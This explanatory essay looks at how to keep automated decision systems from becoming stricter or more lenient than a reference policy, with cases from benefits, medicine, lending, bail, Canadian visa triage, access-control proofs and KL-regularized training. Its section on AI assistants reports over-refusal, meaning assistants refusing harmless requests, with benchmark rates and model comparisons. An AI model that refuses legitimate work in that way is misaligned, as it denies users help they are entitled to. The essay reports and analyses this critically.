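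The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is treating nobody, the worst-case rule with the four-to-one weight would require 87.5% of treated patients to survive before it recommended treatment. Rules with this baseline are never more aggressive than the equal-weight rule, and rules whose baseline is treating everybody are never more cautious than it. A third version, which compares the policy with the best possible policy if h(x) were fully known, tends to fall in between.

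The paper applies the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter threaded into the artery to the lungs as a diagnostic test. On average, the procedure raised deaths within 30 days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, though it may have helped some patients. With equal weights and a simple cutoff, the learned rule recommended the catheter only for patients who had no do-not-resuscitate order and whose estimated chance of surviving two months was below 50%. As the weight on harm rose, the version measured against never using the catheter recommended it for fewer patients and finally for none. Using it for almost nobody might fail to help up to 25% of patients, while using it for almost everybody might harm up to 30%.

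The data came from ordinary practice, not a randomized trial, so these figures rely on the assumption that the recorded patient characteristics include everything relevant that influenced the doctors' choices.

The method also applies to a reference policy, with keeping the reference as "no treatment" and replacing it as "treatment". The harms are then the violations. Unlike a doctor, the agency can count these exactly whenever it can run the reference on the same files. In the 1,000-request example, the system produced 50 new approvals and 20 new denials. If each new denial counts w times as much as each new approval, switching is worthwhile as long as w is no more than 2.5. The per-case bound is the limiting case, in which w is so large that no number of new approvals can make up for one new denial.

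A high w favors whoever the old rules favored. A household that the reference wrongly refused for years suffers as much from another refusal as a newly refused household does, but helping it counts for less in judging the switch. This matters little if the reference is fair, or if people have planned around it by signing a lease. If the reference unjustly excluded some group, the agency should correct it before using it as a bound, though a one-sided bound at least leaves room for that correction.

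### When leniency does the harm

So far the costs of a wrong approval have been modest sums that fall on a public budget. In lending they are larger, and some fall on the applicant. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, has a tutorial on cost-sensitive decisions that uses a standard German dataset of loan applications. Under the costs supplied with the dataset, lending to someone who defaults costs five times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. A lender with those costs should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six, which includes some people who are almost five times as likely to repay as to default.

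Elkan points out that the published table mixes two baselines, because it counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost but doesn't count the profit from accepting one as a gain. Correcting this changes the totals but not the one-in-six threshold. The table is also limited here because it includes only the bank's money. A refused borrower may lose a house or a business, and one who defaults may lose a house and a good credit record.

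A never-stricter bound would be expensive for such a lender when conditions change. Suppose the reference policy dates from a boom, and a recession then raises the default rate to 30% in one group it approves. The lender would have to keep lending to that group, and for every 100 loans it would lose 150 units on defaults and earn 70 on the rest. It could update the reference every year, but then the bound would no longer prevent gradual tightening. For lending, a threshold with some allowance for the borrower's losses seems better than a bound in either direction.

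With access permissions, the harm from leniency falls mainly on people other than the requester. Someone who wrongly gains access to a file can keep a copy even after the mistake is corrected, whereas an employee who is wrongly refused can usually ask an administrator and get in the same day. Strictness also makes sense because the data belong to somebody else. The suitable bound therefore keeps the system from ever being more permissive than the reference policy. But this bound can also do harm. If a hospital system refuses an emergency doctor a patient's record, the patient may die, so the system needs an override that staff can review afterwards.

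### Bail and the price of a release-only rule

Bail is the hardest of these cases because both errors are serious. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to base that decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could predict this better than judges do.

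The researchers used records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained the algorithm to use a defendant's criminal record and current charges to predict failure to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under state law. In the study's New York totals, "crime" means missed court dates, though the researchers also checked rearrests.

Testing the algorithm was difficult because the records include outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. The researchers got around this partly by using differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The records include every outcome this comparison needs, since all of those people had been released. They then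 compared the remaining crime with the crime in the stricter judges' caseloads.

A broader simulation ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released the safest, using estimated outcomes for those whom judges had jailed. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Crime fell in every category the study examined, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These results matter because judges might have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violent crime or reducing those disparities.

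A bound that forbids the algorithm from jailing anyone the judge would release would rule out both results. If the number in jail must stay the same, each additional release requires an additional detention, which the bound forbids, so the algorithm would have to copy the judges exactly. If crime must not rise, the only additional people it could release are those who would commit no crime, and no algorithm can identify them with certainty. Both gains come from jailing risky defendants whom judges release and releasing safe ones whom they jail. Many such swaps were possible because judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants.

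An invented example shows what is lost by imposing the bound. Suppose judges release 750 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 250. Of those released, 120 miss court. The algorithm finds 100 jailed defendants with a 6% risk of missing court if released, and 10 released defendants with a 60% risk.

| | In jail | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 250 | 120 |
| Release-only rule: free the 100 | 150 | 126 |
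| With swaps: free the 100, jail the 10 | 160 | 120 |

The release-only rule achieves most of the reduction in jailing but leads to 6 more missed court dates. Avoiding those 6 would mean jailing 10 people whom a judge had released, 4 of whom would have appeared in court. A city that mainly wants fewer people in jail therefore gives up little by adopting the bound, but it doesn't help a city that mainly wants less crime, because a release-only rule can never reduce crime below the level that results from the judges' decisions.

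A defendant has a strong claim against detention by an algorithm where the law requires release. It's harder to see why anyone should have a right to a particular judge's leniency, especially when another judge might have jailed the same person. So the bound should apply to releases that the law guarantees, and a threshold should apply to the rest. If a city still wants to keep algorithms from adding detentions, it can let them recommend only release, but then they can't swap detentions by detaining some people judges would release in place of others they would detain.

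### Refusals by AI assistants

AI assistants such as chatbots handle large numbers of requests, answering most and refusing some as dangerous. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, wastes the user's time and can stop legitimate work, while answering a harmful one may help somebody attack a computer network or make a weapon.

The threshold formula explains much of the over-refusal. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the assistant should refuse as soon as the chance of misuse passes about one in a thousand. Nearly all the people it refuses near that threshold are harmless. A developer who worries about catastrophic misuse will accept many such refusals, although the ratio of the two harms is largely guesswork.

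Measured rates of refusing harmless requests vary widely with the model and the questions. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless test requests and its predecessor 0.05%, a difference well within the margin of error. Rates are far higher on harmless questions written to sound dangerous. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken input on such questions, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models of the kind a court could run on its own computers refused more harmless requests when the prompt described a criminal-law setting, which is where a court would use them.

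More refusals don't reliably bring more safety. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them small and a few years old, refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. The two rates had almost no correlation across the models (r = −0.03).

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
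|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B refused less often than Llama-3-8B and gave fewer unsafe answers, so Llama's extra refusals did not make it safer in this comparison. Some of the figures for unsafe answers are less certain than the refusal figures, because the two AI models that graded the responses often disagreed about what was unsafe.

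Newer models differ just as widely on biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 questions about protein design, grouped in threes. Each group posed the same task at three risk tiers: for a harmless human protein, for a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and for a toxin or a protein from a still more tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ran from below 1% to about 95%. The study also scored how well each model told the tiers apart, by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless tier from its rate on the riskiest. Grok 4.20 had the best score, though six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest questions, which suggests that the update mostly added refusals of harmless ones. Even the questions in the riskiest tier had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing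 them was not always right.

A rule that a new assistant may never refuse what the old one answered would have prevented that kind of change, but it would also require the new assistant to keep answering dangerous requests that the old one answered. In *RefusalBench*, three models refused at most 1.3% of a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, and a successor held to the bound could not fix this. The bound would also have prevented both changes that Anthropic reported in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5: in tests of cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding tool, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

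The developer can avoid this by splitting the requests. The new model must be no stricter than the old one on requests that reviewers have judged harmless, and no more permissive on those they have judged dangerous. Only the unclear requests in between need a threshold. Meeting both bounds looks feasible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But progress on one side doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but did somewhat worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests.

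Sending blocked requests to an older model is another way to reduce the harm of a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made its safeguards deliberately cautious and sent the requests they caught to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect some legitimate scientific and security work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it affected something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries, and argued that the realistic alternative was to use the older model for everything.

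On this view, the older model, Opus 4.8, is the reference policy. A user whose request trips the safeguards gets the answer Opus 4.8 would have given, so the safeguards alone never make the service stricter than Opus 4.8. The service as a whole could still be stricter if Fable 5 refused a request that Opus 4.8 would have answered.

### Which direction suits which decision

The table applies these reasons to the decisions discussed so far. Each entry assumes the usual payment arrangements and means of appeal, and changing either can change the answer.

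| Decision | Direction of the bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | Never stricter than the written rules | The law entitles the household to payment, and the agency can recover part of a wrong one |
| Health coverage by an insurer on fixed payments | Never stricter than the public program | The patient has an entitlement, and the insurer gains from denials |
| Risky medical procedures | No hard bound; extra weight on harm caused by the procedure | Both using and withholding the procedure can kill, and nobody can observe which patients it harms |
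| Bail, where the law guarantees release | Never stricter than the law | The defendant has an entitlement, and lost months in jail can't be restored |
| Other bail decisions | No hard bound; a threshold | Grave harm can fall on the defendant or on the public, and a bound forbids useful swaps |
| Consumer loans | No hard bound; a threshold that counts the borrower's losses | A bad loan can hurt both sides, and default risks change with the economy |
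| Loans arranged by a broker on commission | Never more permissive than the lender's rules | The broker gains from approvals |
| Access to other people's data | Never more permissive than the existing permissions, with an emergency override | Nobody can recall a copied file, and a refused user can usually ask again |
| AI assistants, requests judged harmless | Never stricter than the previous model | A refusal has a cost and prevents no harm |
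| AI assistants, requests judged dangerous | Never more permissive than the previous model | The harm falls on third parties and may be permanent |
| AI assistants, unclear requests | No hard bound; a threshold | Either error is possible, and the previous model may have been wrong |

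## How is a one-sided bound built into a decision system?

An agency can try to keep its new system from ever being stricter than the reference policy by blocking stricter decisions as the system makes them, sending possible denials to a person, penalizing violations during training, or proving that written rules satisfy the bound before they take effect. Only blocking and proof guarantee the bound in every case. Human review and training penalties can reduce violations but can't rule them out.

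### A guard at the moment of decision

The simplest design runs the learned system and the reference on the same file and approves if either one approves. Software that checks a system's decision before it takes effect, and can overrule it, is called a run-time guard. With 1 for approve and 0 for deny, the guarded decision is

g(x) = max(n(x), r(x)).

The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, so g(x) ≥ r(x) for every x, which is the per-case bound. This proof assumes nothing about n, so it holds even if the agency trained the model badly or nobody understands how the model works. It does assume that the reference gets the same facts as the model and returns an answer. If the reference crashes on a file, the agency has to approve the request or hold it until the reference runs again.

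In the 1,000-request example, the guard restores the 20 approvals that the new system would have taken away, so it approves 850 requests and denies 150. The agency needs to run the reference only on the 170 requests that the new system denies, because the others pass anyway.

The guard also keeps every wrong approval the reference makes, because when the reference approves an ineligible household, r(x) = 1 and the guard approves it regardless of the model's output. The household whose bank account appears on six other claims still gets its money. Any wrong approvals among the new system's 50 add to these. A guarded system therefore never makes fewer wrong approvals than its reference, and the agency can reduce them only by changing the reference.

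With fixed answers, the model's output matters only for the 200 requests that the reference denies. Skill at spotting overpayments among the other 800 doesn't change any decisions, so the agency should train and test the model on the kind of request the reference denies.

For graded decisions, the guard takes the less severe result. If the reference would pay 500 a month and the new system 400, the household gets 500. Benefits with two components need more care, because taking the better value of each can cost more than either policy would. In the earlier example, the reference granted 500 a month for 12 months (6,000 in total) and the new system 400 a month for 18 months (7,200). Combining the better values satisfies the bound but pays 500 a month for 18 months, or 9,000. A cheaper guard pays the reference's whole package whenever the new system's package is lower on any component.

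### One random number for both policies

Some policies produce only a probability of approval. If each policy draws its decision independently and the guard approves when either does, the guard satisfies the bound but can be much more lenient than either policy. For example, if the reference approves a certain kind of request with probability 0.7 and the new system with probability 0.6, the guard approves 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of such requests.

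The agency could instead approve with the larger probability, 0.7, using a single new draw. This satisfies g(x) ≥ r(x), but because the draws are separate, the agency would again deny where the reference approves, in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases.

The remedy described earlier, comparing both policies' approval probabilities with the same random number u, solves both problems. The guard approves if u is below the larger probability.

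| Value of u | Reference | New system | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Approves | Denies | Approves |
| 0.7 or above | Denies | Denies | Denies |

Whenever the reference approves, u is below r(x), so it is also below the larger of r(x) and n(x), and the guard approves. The guarantee now holds for every draw as well as for the probabilities. The guard approves 70% of these requests, the lowest rate the bound allows.

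The same method works for amounts. Each policy lists its possible payments from highest to lowest, and u determines the position on both lists. If the reference pays 1,000 or nothing with equal probability and the new system always pays 500, the guard pays 1,000 when u is below 0.5 and 500 otherwise. The agency has to store u with each case, because otherwise nobody can later work out what the reference would have decided in that draw.

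### Software approves, people deny

A guard needs a reference that a computer can run. If the reference is instead the judgement of experienced officials, an agency can let software approve clear cases and send every possible denial to an official. Some US states now require health insurers to work this way. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has done so with visitor visas since 2018.

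IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, describes three models that sort applications, one for China, one for India and one for the rest of the world. The models automatically approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications. An officer then checks admissibility, which includes security and criminal record, and makes the final decision. None of the department's systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives people the department had already approved to visit in the past ten years as an example of straightforward applicants, and reports that officers could process the eligibility of simple files 87% faster.

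*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment for the visitor visa system and a review by Canada's National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, a series of simple questions about an application leading to a result. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months. Retraining can change which applicants get automatic approval, but it can't produce an automatic refusal.

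Federal rules did not require this design. The visitor visa system has an impact level of 2 out of 4, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision only at levels 3 and 4. The department has automated more of the approval in a few programs. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two in which software gives final approval to some applications, the electronic travel authorization and an emergency measure for Ukrainians.

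IRCC argues in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers work permits for people already in Canada, that its tools can't hurt applicants because they only approve applications and never refuse them. As with California's law on insurers, that holds only if officers decide the remaining files as they would have without the tools.

Whether the triage results influence officers may depend on what the officers see. According to Das and colleagues, visitor visa officers don't learn the system's rules or receive any information about its analysis. Work permit officers receive a spreadsheet that shows the triage result for each application. Their manual explains that the groups are administrative and provide no guidance on risk, and the department trains them not to let the results sway them. Even without seeing the analysis, an officer who has to assess eligibility can probably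 guess that the software did not approve it. The department also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

Officers also now see mostly doubtful cases, whereas before they saw many easy approvals. This change might make them more suspicious, or the time they save might help them find reasons to approve. A Canadian government review of a similar model, the *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, notes that procedures stay the same for applications without automatic approval. But officers can follow the same procedures and still refuse more people.

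The department mostly checks whether its software approves too many applications. It sends a share of automatically approved visitor applications to officers for full review, and for work permits it monitors whether officers would have made the same approvals as the tools. To find out whether officers have become stricter with everyone else, the department would also need to give them a random sample of applications that had not gone through triage and compare refusal rates.

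Other software can also affect refusals without issuing any. Since 2023 the department has used machine learning to find patterns in past fraud and to pick out applications for extra verification. A separate step keeps the tool's output from going directly to the officer who decides, but the extra verification can still turn up grounds for refusal that an officer would have missed. If the reference policy is what officers did before the tool existed, the per-case bound would forbid these refusals, even though some of them will be correct.

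Applicants see little of this. Das and colleagues read Reddit discussions in which people tried to guess why officers had refused them and compared waiting times of 270 to 400 days. The discussions can't show whether triage made anyone's wait longer, but they suggest that an agency should decide in advance whether a later approval counts as a less favourable decision, because this design gives some people faster answers than others.

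### Do reviewers catch wrong denials?

When a system recommends denials, the agency may hope that human reviewers will reverse the bad ones. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on such review and concluded that most of the evidence is against them. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

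Explanations don't seem to help either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. A caseworker who reads a plausible reason for a denial may be more likely to uphold it.

Other research gives less reason for pessimism about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had little reason to check the advice. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Green himself mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

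Even so, experts would have to catch nearly every wrong denial to satisfy a per-case bound. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. If caseworkers upheld the new system's denials at that rate, whether or not the reference would have approved, 14 of the 20 violations in the 1,000-request example would remain. The number could be higher, because reviewers may miss the most serious errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

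Reviewers can also make decisions stricter. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. Those detentions violate the bound if the reference is the tool or a written rule, but not if it is the judge's own judgement.

This evidence mostly concerns people who see a recommendation, so it applies less to Canada's visa officers, who get no recommendation to refuse. It applies more directly to an insurer's reviewer who reads a prediction that a patient should already have left hospital. An agency with written rules can avoid the problem by running the guard first and sending only the remaining 150 denials to caseworkers, whose only power is to approve. A careless caseworker may then miss a chance to help someone, but can't cause a violation.

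### Penalizing the shortfall in training

Sometimes the agency can consult the reference only during development. It might pay experienced caseworkers to judge several thousand old files but be unable to afford them for every new one. It can then build their judgement into training by adding a penalty for strictness. The shortfall on a case is

s(x) = max(0, r(x) − n(x)).

If the reference approves a case with probability 0.9 and the new system with probability 0.6, the shortfall is 0.3. If the probabilities are reversed, the shortfall is zero. Training minimizes the usual error loss plus λ times the average shortfall, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

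With fixed answers, the average shortfall is the violation rate. In the 1,000-request example it is 20 / 1,000, or 2%. The 50 new approvals can't offset it, because the formula sets each negative difference to zero before averaging. Averaging first would give 80% − 83% = −3%, so there would be no penalty and training would enforce only the average bound.

The housing agency's costs show how λ works. A wrong approval costs 2,000 and a wrong denial 6,000. For a household with probability p of being eligible, denial saves an expected 2,000 − 8,000p compared with approval. If the reference approves the household, denial now also costs λ. Training therefore favors denial when p is below

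(2,000 − λ) / 8,000.

Without a penalty, this is the 25% threshold from before. A λ of 800 lowers it to 15%, and a λ of 1,600 lowers it to 5%. At 2,000, denying a household that the reference approves is never worthwhile, so in theory a large enough penalty removes every violation.

That result assumes the model can choose the best answer for each file separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all files, so a change that fixes one violation can create another. The agency could raise λ until violations disappear from its training data, but the resulting model might avoid them by approving almost everyone. Even without violations in the training data, the model may still violate the bound by denying a household whose circumstances did not appear there.

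A low average shortfall can also mislead the agency, because many households may still fall just below the cutoff and be denied. Suppose both policies approve households with a probability of at least 0.50. A household with 0.52 under the reference and 0.49 under the new system has a shortfall of 0.03 but loses its benefit. Another with 0.99 and 0.60 has a shortfall of 0.39 and keeps it.

Developers often square penalties to make training smoother, but squaring weakens this one. Lowering the approval probability by s saves (2,000 − 8,000p) × s in expected costs, while the penalty grows only with s², so the saving is always larger when s is very small. At p = 5% and a penalty weight of 8,000, the optimal shortfall s is 0.1. Raising the weight tenfold cuts it to 0.01, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

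Experience with model updates also suggests that training alone leaves some violations. *Positive-Congruent Training* proposed focal distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one and gives extra weight to the examples the old model got right. The new model is then less likely to copy the old one's mistakes than it would be under ordinary distillation, which weights every example equally. An agency could adapt the method by giving extra weight to cases the reference approved, whether or not the approvals were correct.

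The researchers reduced flips further, without reducing accuracy, by using several networks as the old model. *ELODI* (2022) helps explain why this works. Individual networks disagree most about the examples that tend to flip, and combining their outputs evens out those differences. This suggests that some of the housing agency's 20 violations may come from chance in training rather than from what the model learned about the households. Training several models and averaging their outputs might remove those violations with little extra effort.

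Some flips are harder to remove. Both *ELODI* and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) point out that a new model can be highly confident in an error the old model did not make. The 2025 paper mentions misleading patterns in the training data as one cause. An agency that sends only borderline denials to a person would miss these cases. The methods in all three papers are designed to reduce flips while keeping accuracy high, and none guarantees zero flips.

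### Proving the bound for written rules

If both the reference and the new policy are written rules, software can check the bound for every possible case before the new rules take effect. With the rules written as logical formulas, R for the reference and N for the new rules, the check searches for a case x that satisfies

R(x) and not N(x).

A case violates the per-case bound if the reference policy approves it and the new rules deny it. The search for such a case uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks logical statements about numbers and text. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the new rules satisfy the bound. Otherwise it returns an example.

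Suppose the housing agency's reference approves households with a monthly income below 1,800, or below 2,100 if they have children. A simpler new rule sets the limit at 1,700 plus 400 per child. Families with one child keep the same limit, and larger families get a higher one. But the solver would return a case such as a childless applicant with an income of 1,750, whom only the reference approves. A test on a few hundred old files could easily miss childless applicants with incomes between 1,700 and 1,800.

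AWS uses this method on a large scale for access permissions. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that checks whether one policy allows everything another does. Customers can use it to set a lower or an upper limit on access. These checks are extremely hard in the worst case, but in practice Zelkova completes 99% of them in under 160 milliseconds.

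One Zelkova example also shows the limits of a one-sided check. The first policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everybody read the whole course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first does, so it is never stricter. But the second policy also lets strangers read the class roster, and only the reverse check, whether the first policy allows everything the second does, would catch that.

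AWS offers the opposite check in IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for reviewing customers' permissions. According to AWS, the tool's CheckNoNewAccess function tests whether an updated policy allows anything the existing one does not. Swapping the two policies should turn it into a test for strictness. If a customer submits the old policy as the "update" and the new one as the "existing" policy, any new access the tool finds is access that the old policy allows and the new one denies.

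Cedar, a language from AWS for writing permissions, lets programmers check whether new rules are stricter or looser than the old ones. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give the example of a to-do list app. The original rules let users create lists and see the ones they own, and a separate rule stops interns from creating any. A rewrite merges the restriction on interns into the general rule. Cedar's solver then finds an intern who could see his own lists before and no longer can. Limiting the restriction to creating lists fixes the problem. In the researchers' tests, such checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

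A guard has to combine the two policies' final decisions rather than their separate rules. In Cedar, copying the reference's rules into the new policy works as a guard only if the new policy contains no rules that forbid access, because those override any permission, as the blocking rule did in the photo-sharing example.

A solver can also guide software that writes rules. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts Cedar policies from a plain description. Before drafting begins, a person or another model reviews what each requirement means, and the system builds floors and ceilings from the approved statements. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, so it works as a reference under the never-stricter rule. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow. When a draft fails a check, the system sends the language model an instruction to loosen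 or tighten it, along with any example the solver found. The process produced a passing policy on all 221 test tasks.

These proofs hold only for the facts as the rules define them. In one example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download an album's tracks. If the system records "band member" as a general role, members of any other band can download them too, and no later check can detect the mistake. The housing agency would have a similar problem if its new rules counted a lodger's rent as income and the old ones did not. A solver that treated "income" as the same number in both would prove a bound that doesn't hold for households with lodgers.

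The method works for access rules partly because the languages they are written in are deliberately simple. Cedar has no general loops, and Cutler and colleagues warn that more expressive languages may be impossible to analyze precisely. Each path through a decision tree like the one in Canada's visa system is a simple if-then rule, so a solver could compare two such trees directly.

Large neural networks are much harder to check. In one common design, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a solver may have to try both cases for every unit. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, which makes small networks manageable, but large language models have billions of parameters.

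A benefit file may also contain letters and scanned documents, and nobody can write a formula that separates plausible letters from gibberish. A solver could therefore return a meaningless string that the old model happens to approve and the new one denies. The agency can still prove the bound for such a model by putting a guard around it, because the proof for max(n(x), r(x)) doesn't depend on how n works.

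## Does a KL penalty stop a system from becoming stricter?

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a large model near a reference policy during training, but it doesn't stop the model from becoming stricter. It only penalises departures from the reference, in either direction, so the model still denies more often wherever the training reward favours denial. The penalty also discourages leniency, which a one-sided bound allows.

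### The objective and its optimal policy

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the new policy takes action a on a case with facts x, and π_ref(a|x) for the reference's probability. The divergence on that case is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|x) × ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

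KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × average KL(π‖π_ref).

The number β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) describes how developers use this objective to train language models. Developers first train a reward model, which scores answers to a prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with an earlier version of that model as the reference.

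The KL penalty exists because reward models make mistakes. A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model producing such text. The penalty is not meant to protect anyone from refusals.

The optimal policy has an exact formula:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) × exp(reward(x, a) / β) / Z(x).

The exponential multiplies each action's reference probability, raising or lowering it according to the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the objective for any policy π on a case equals β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest only when π = π*, so no other policy does as well.

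### One approve-or-deny case

Suppose the housing agency's reference approves a certain kind of file with probability 0.9. The training reward is 1 for denying it and 0 for approving it, and β is 0.5. Since exp(1 / 0.5) is 7.39, the formula gives

| | Reference probability | Multiplied by exp(reward / β) | After dividing by 1.639 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| Deny | 0.1 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

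Approval falls from 90% to about 55% even though the penalty works as designed. The reward and β affect this result only through their ratio, so in the earlier example, where denying a household with a 5% chance of being eligible saved an expected 1,600, a β of 800 would produce the same fall.

The formula divides the reference's odds of approval by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward for denial minus the reward for approval. Here the odds fall from 9:1 to about 1.2:1. When the reward favours denial, Δ is positive and the divisor is greater than 1 for every finite β. The optimal policy therefore violates the per-case bound on every such file where the reference sometimes approves and sometimes denies.

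*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for a model that earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The optimal probability of a correct answer lies above the reference's and below 1, and it approaches the reference's only as β grows without limit. The paper treats this as a drawback because the penalty keeps the model from reaching perfect accuracy. If the model is rewarded for denials instead, the same result means that the penalty is too weak to prevent added strictness, since the optimal policy denies more often than the reference at any finite β.

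A heavier penalty reduces the violation but also limits how much more lenient the system can become. Keeping approval at 89% in the example requires a β of about 9.4, nearly 19 times the original value. With that β, approval would rise only from 90% to about 91% on files where the reward favours approval by 1.

The penalty never removes the violation because KL is almost flat near the reference. A small change in approval probability adds a penalty roughly proportional to the square of the change, so the first few extra denials are barely penalized. The squared shortfall penalty discussed earlier has the same weakness, but the plain shortfall penalty does not.

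### The price of leniency

Lowering approval from 90% to 80% costs

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.044 nats.

Approving everyone incurs a KL penalty of ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105 nats, more than twice as much. Yet an insurance regulator would object only to the first change, since the second denies nobody whom the reference would have approved. Cutting approval to 74% would incur about the same penalty as approving everyone.

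A hard limit on KL for each case has the same defect as a penalty. A limit of 0.044 nats lets the probability of approval be anywhere from 80% to about 98%. The limit does restrict how much stricter the new system can become, but only a limit of zero rules out extra strictness altogether, and that forces the new system to copy the reference.

When a system writes its decisions as text, part of its KL divergence from the reference comes from wording rather than from who gets approved. The 2026 paper on capability retention splits KL into the change in the total probability of correct answers and the changes in wording among correct and among incorrect ones. The same split applies to approvals and denials. A model that makes the reference's decisions but writes shorter letters could therefore have a higher KL than one that keeps the reference's wording but denies more people.

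### A small group in a large average

Training usually penalises KL divergence averaged over many cases. Suppose the reference approves 90% of applicants in every group, and the new system denies everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants and copies the reference for the rest. Within that group the divergence is ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.3 nats. Averaged over all applicants it is 0.023 nats, about half the average divergence produced by lowering everyone's approval rate from 90% to 80%. The overall approval rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points.

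The KL penalty is larger when extra denials are concentrated in one group. Spreading the same number evenly over all applicants would give a divergence of only 0.0004 nats, about a fiftieth as much. But a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. With β at 0.5, denying the whole group scores better than leaving the reference policy unchanged once the reward for denial there exceeds the reward for approval by about 1.3.

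The agency could calculate KL separately for groups it already worries about, such as disabled applicants. That won't help if the new system is stricter with a group nobody thought to list, such as lodgers with irregular earnings. A per-case bound protects those people without anyone having to identify them.

### Reverse and forward KL

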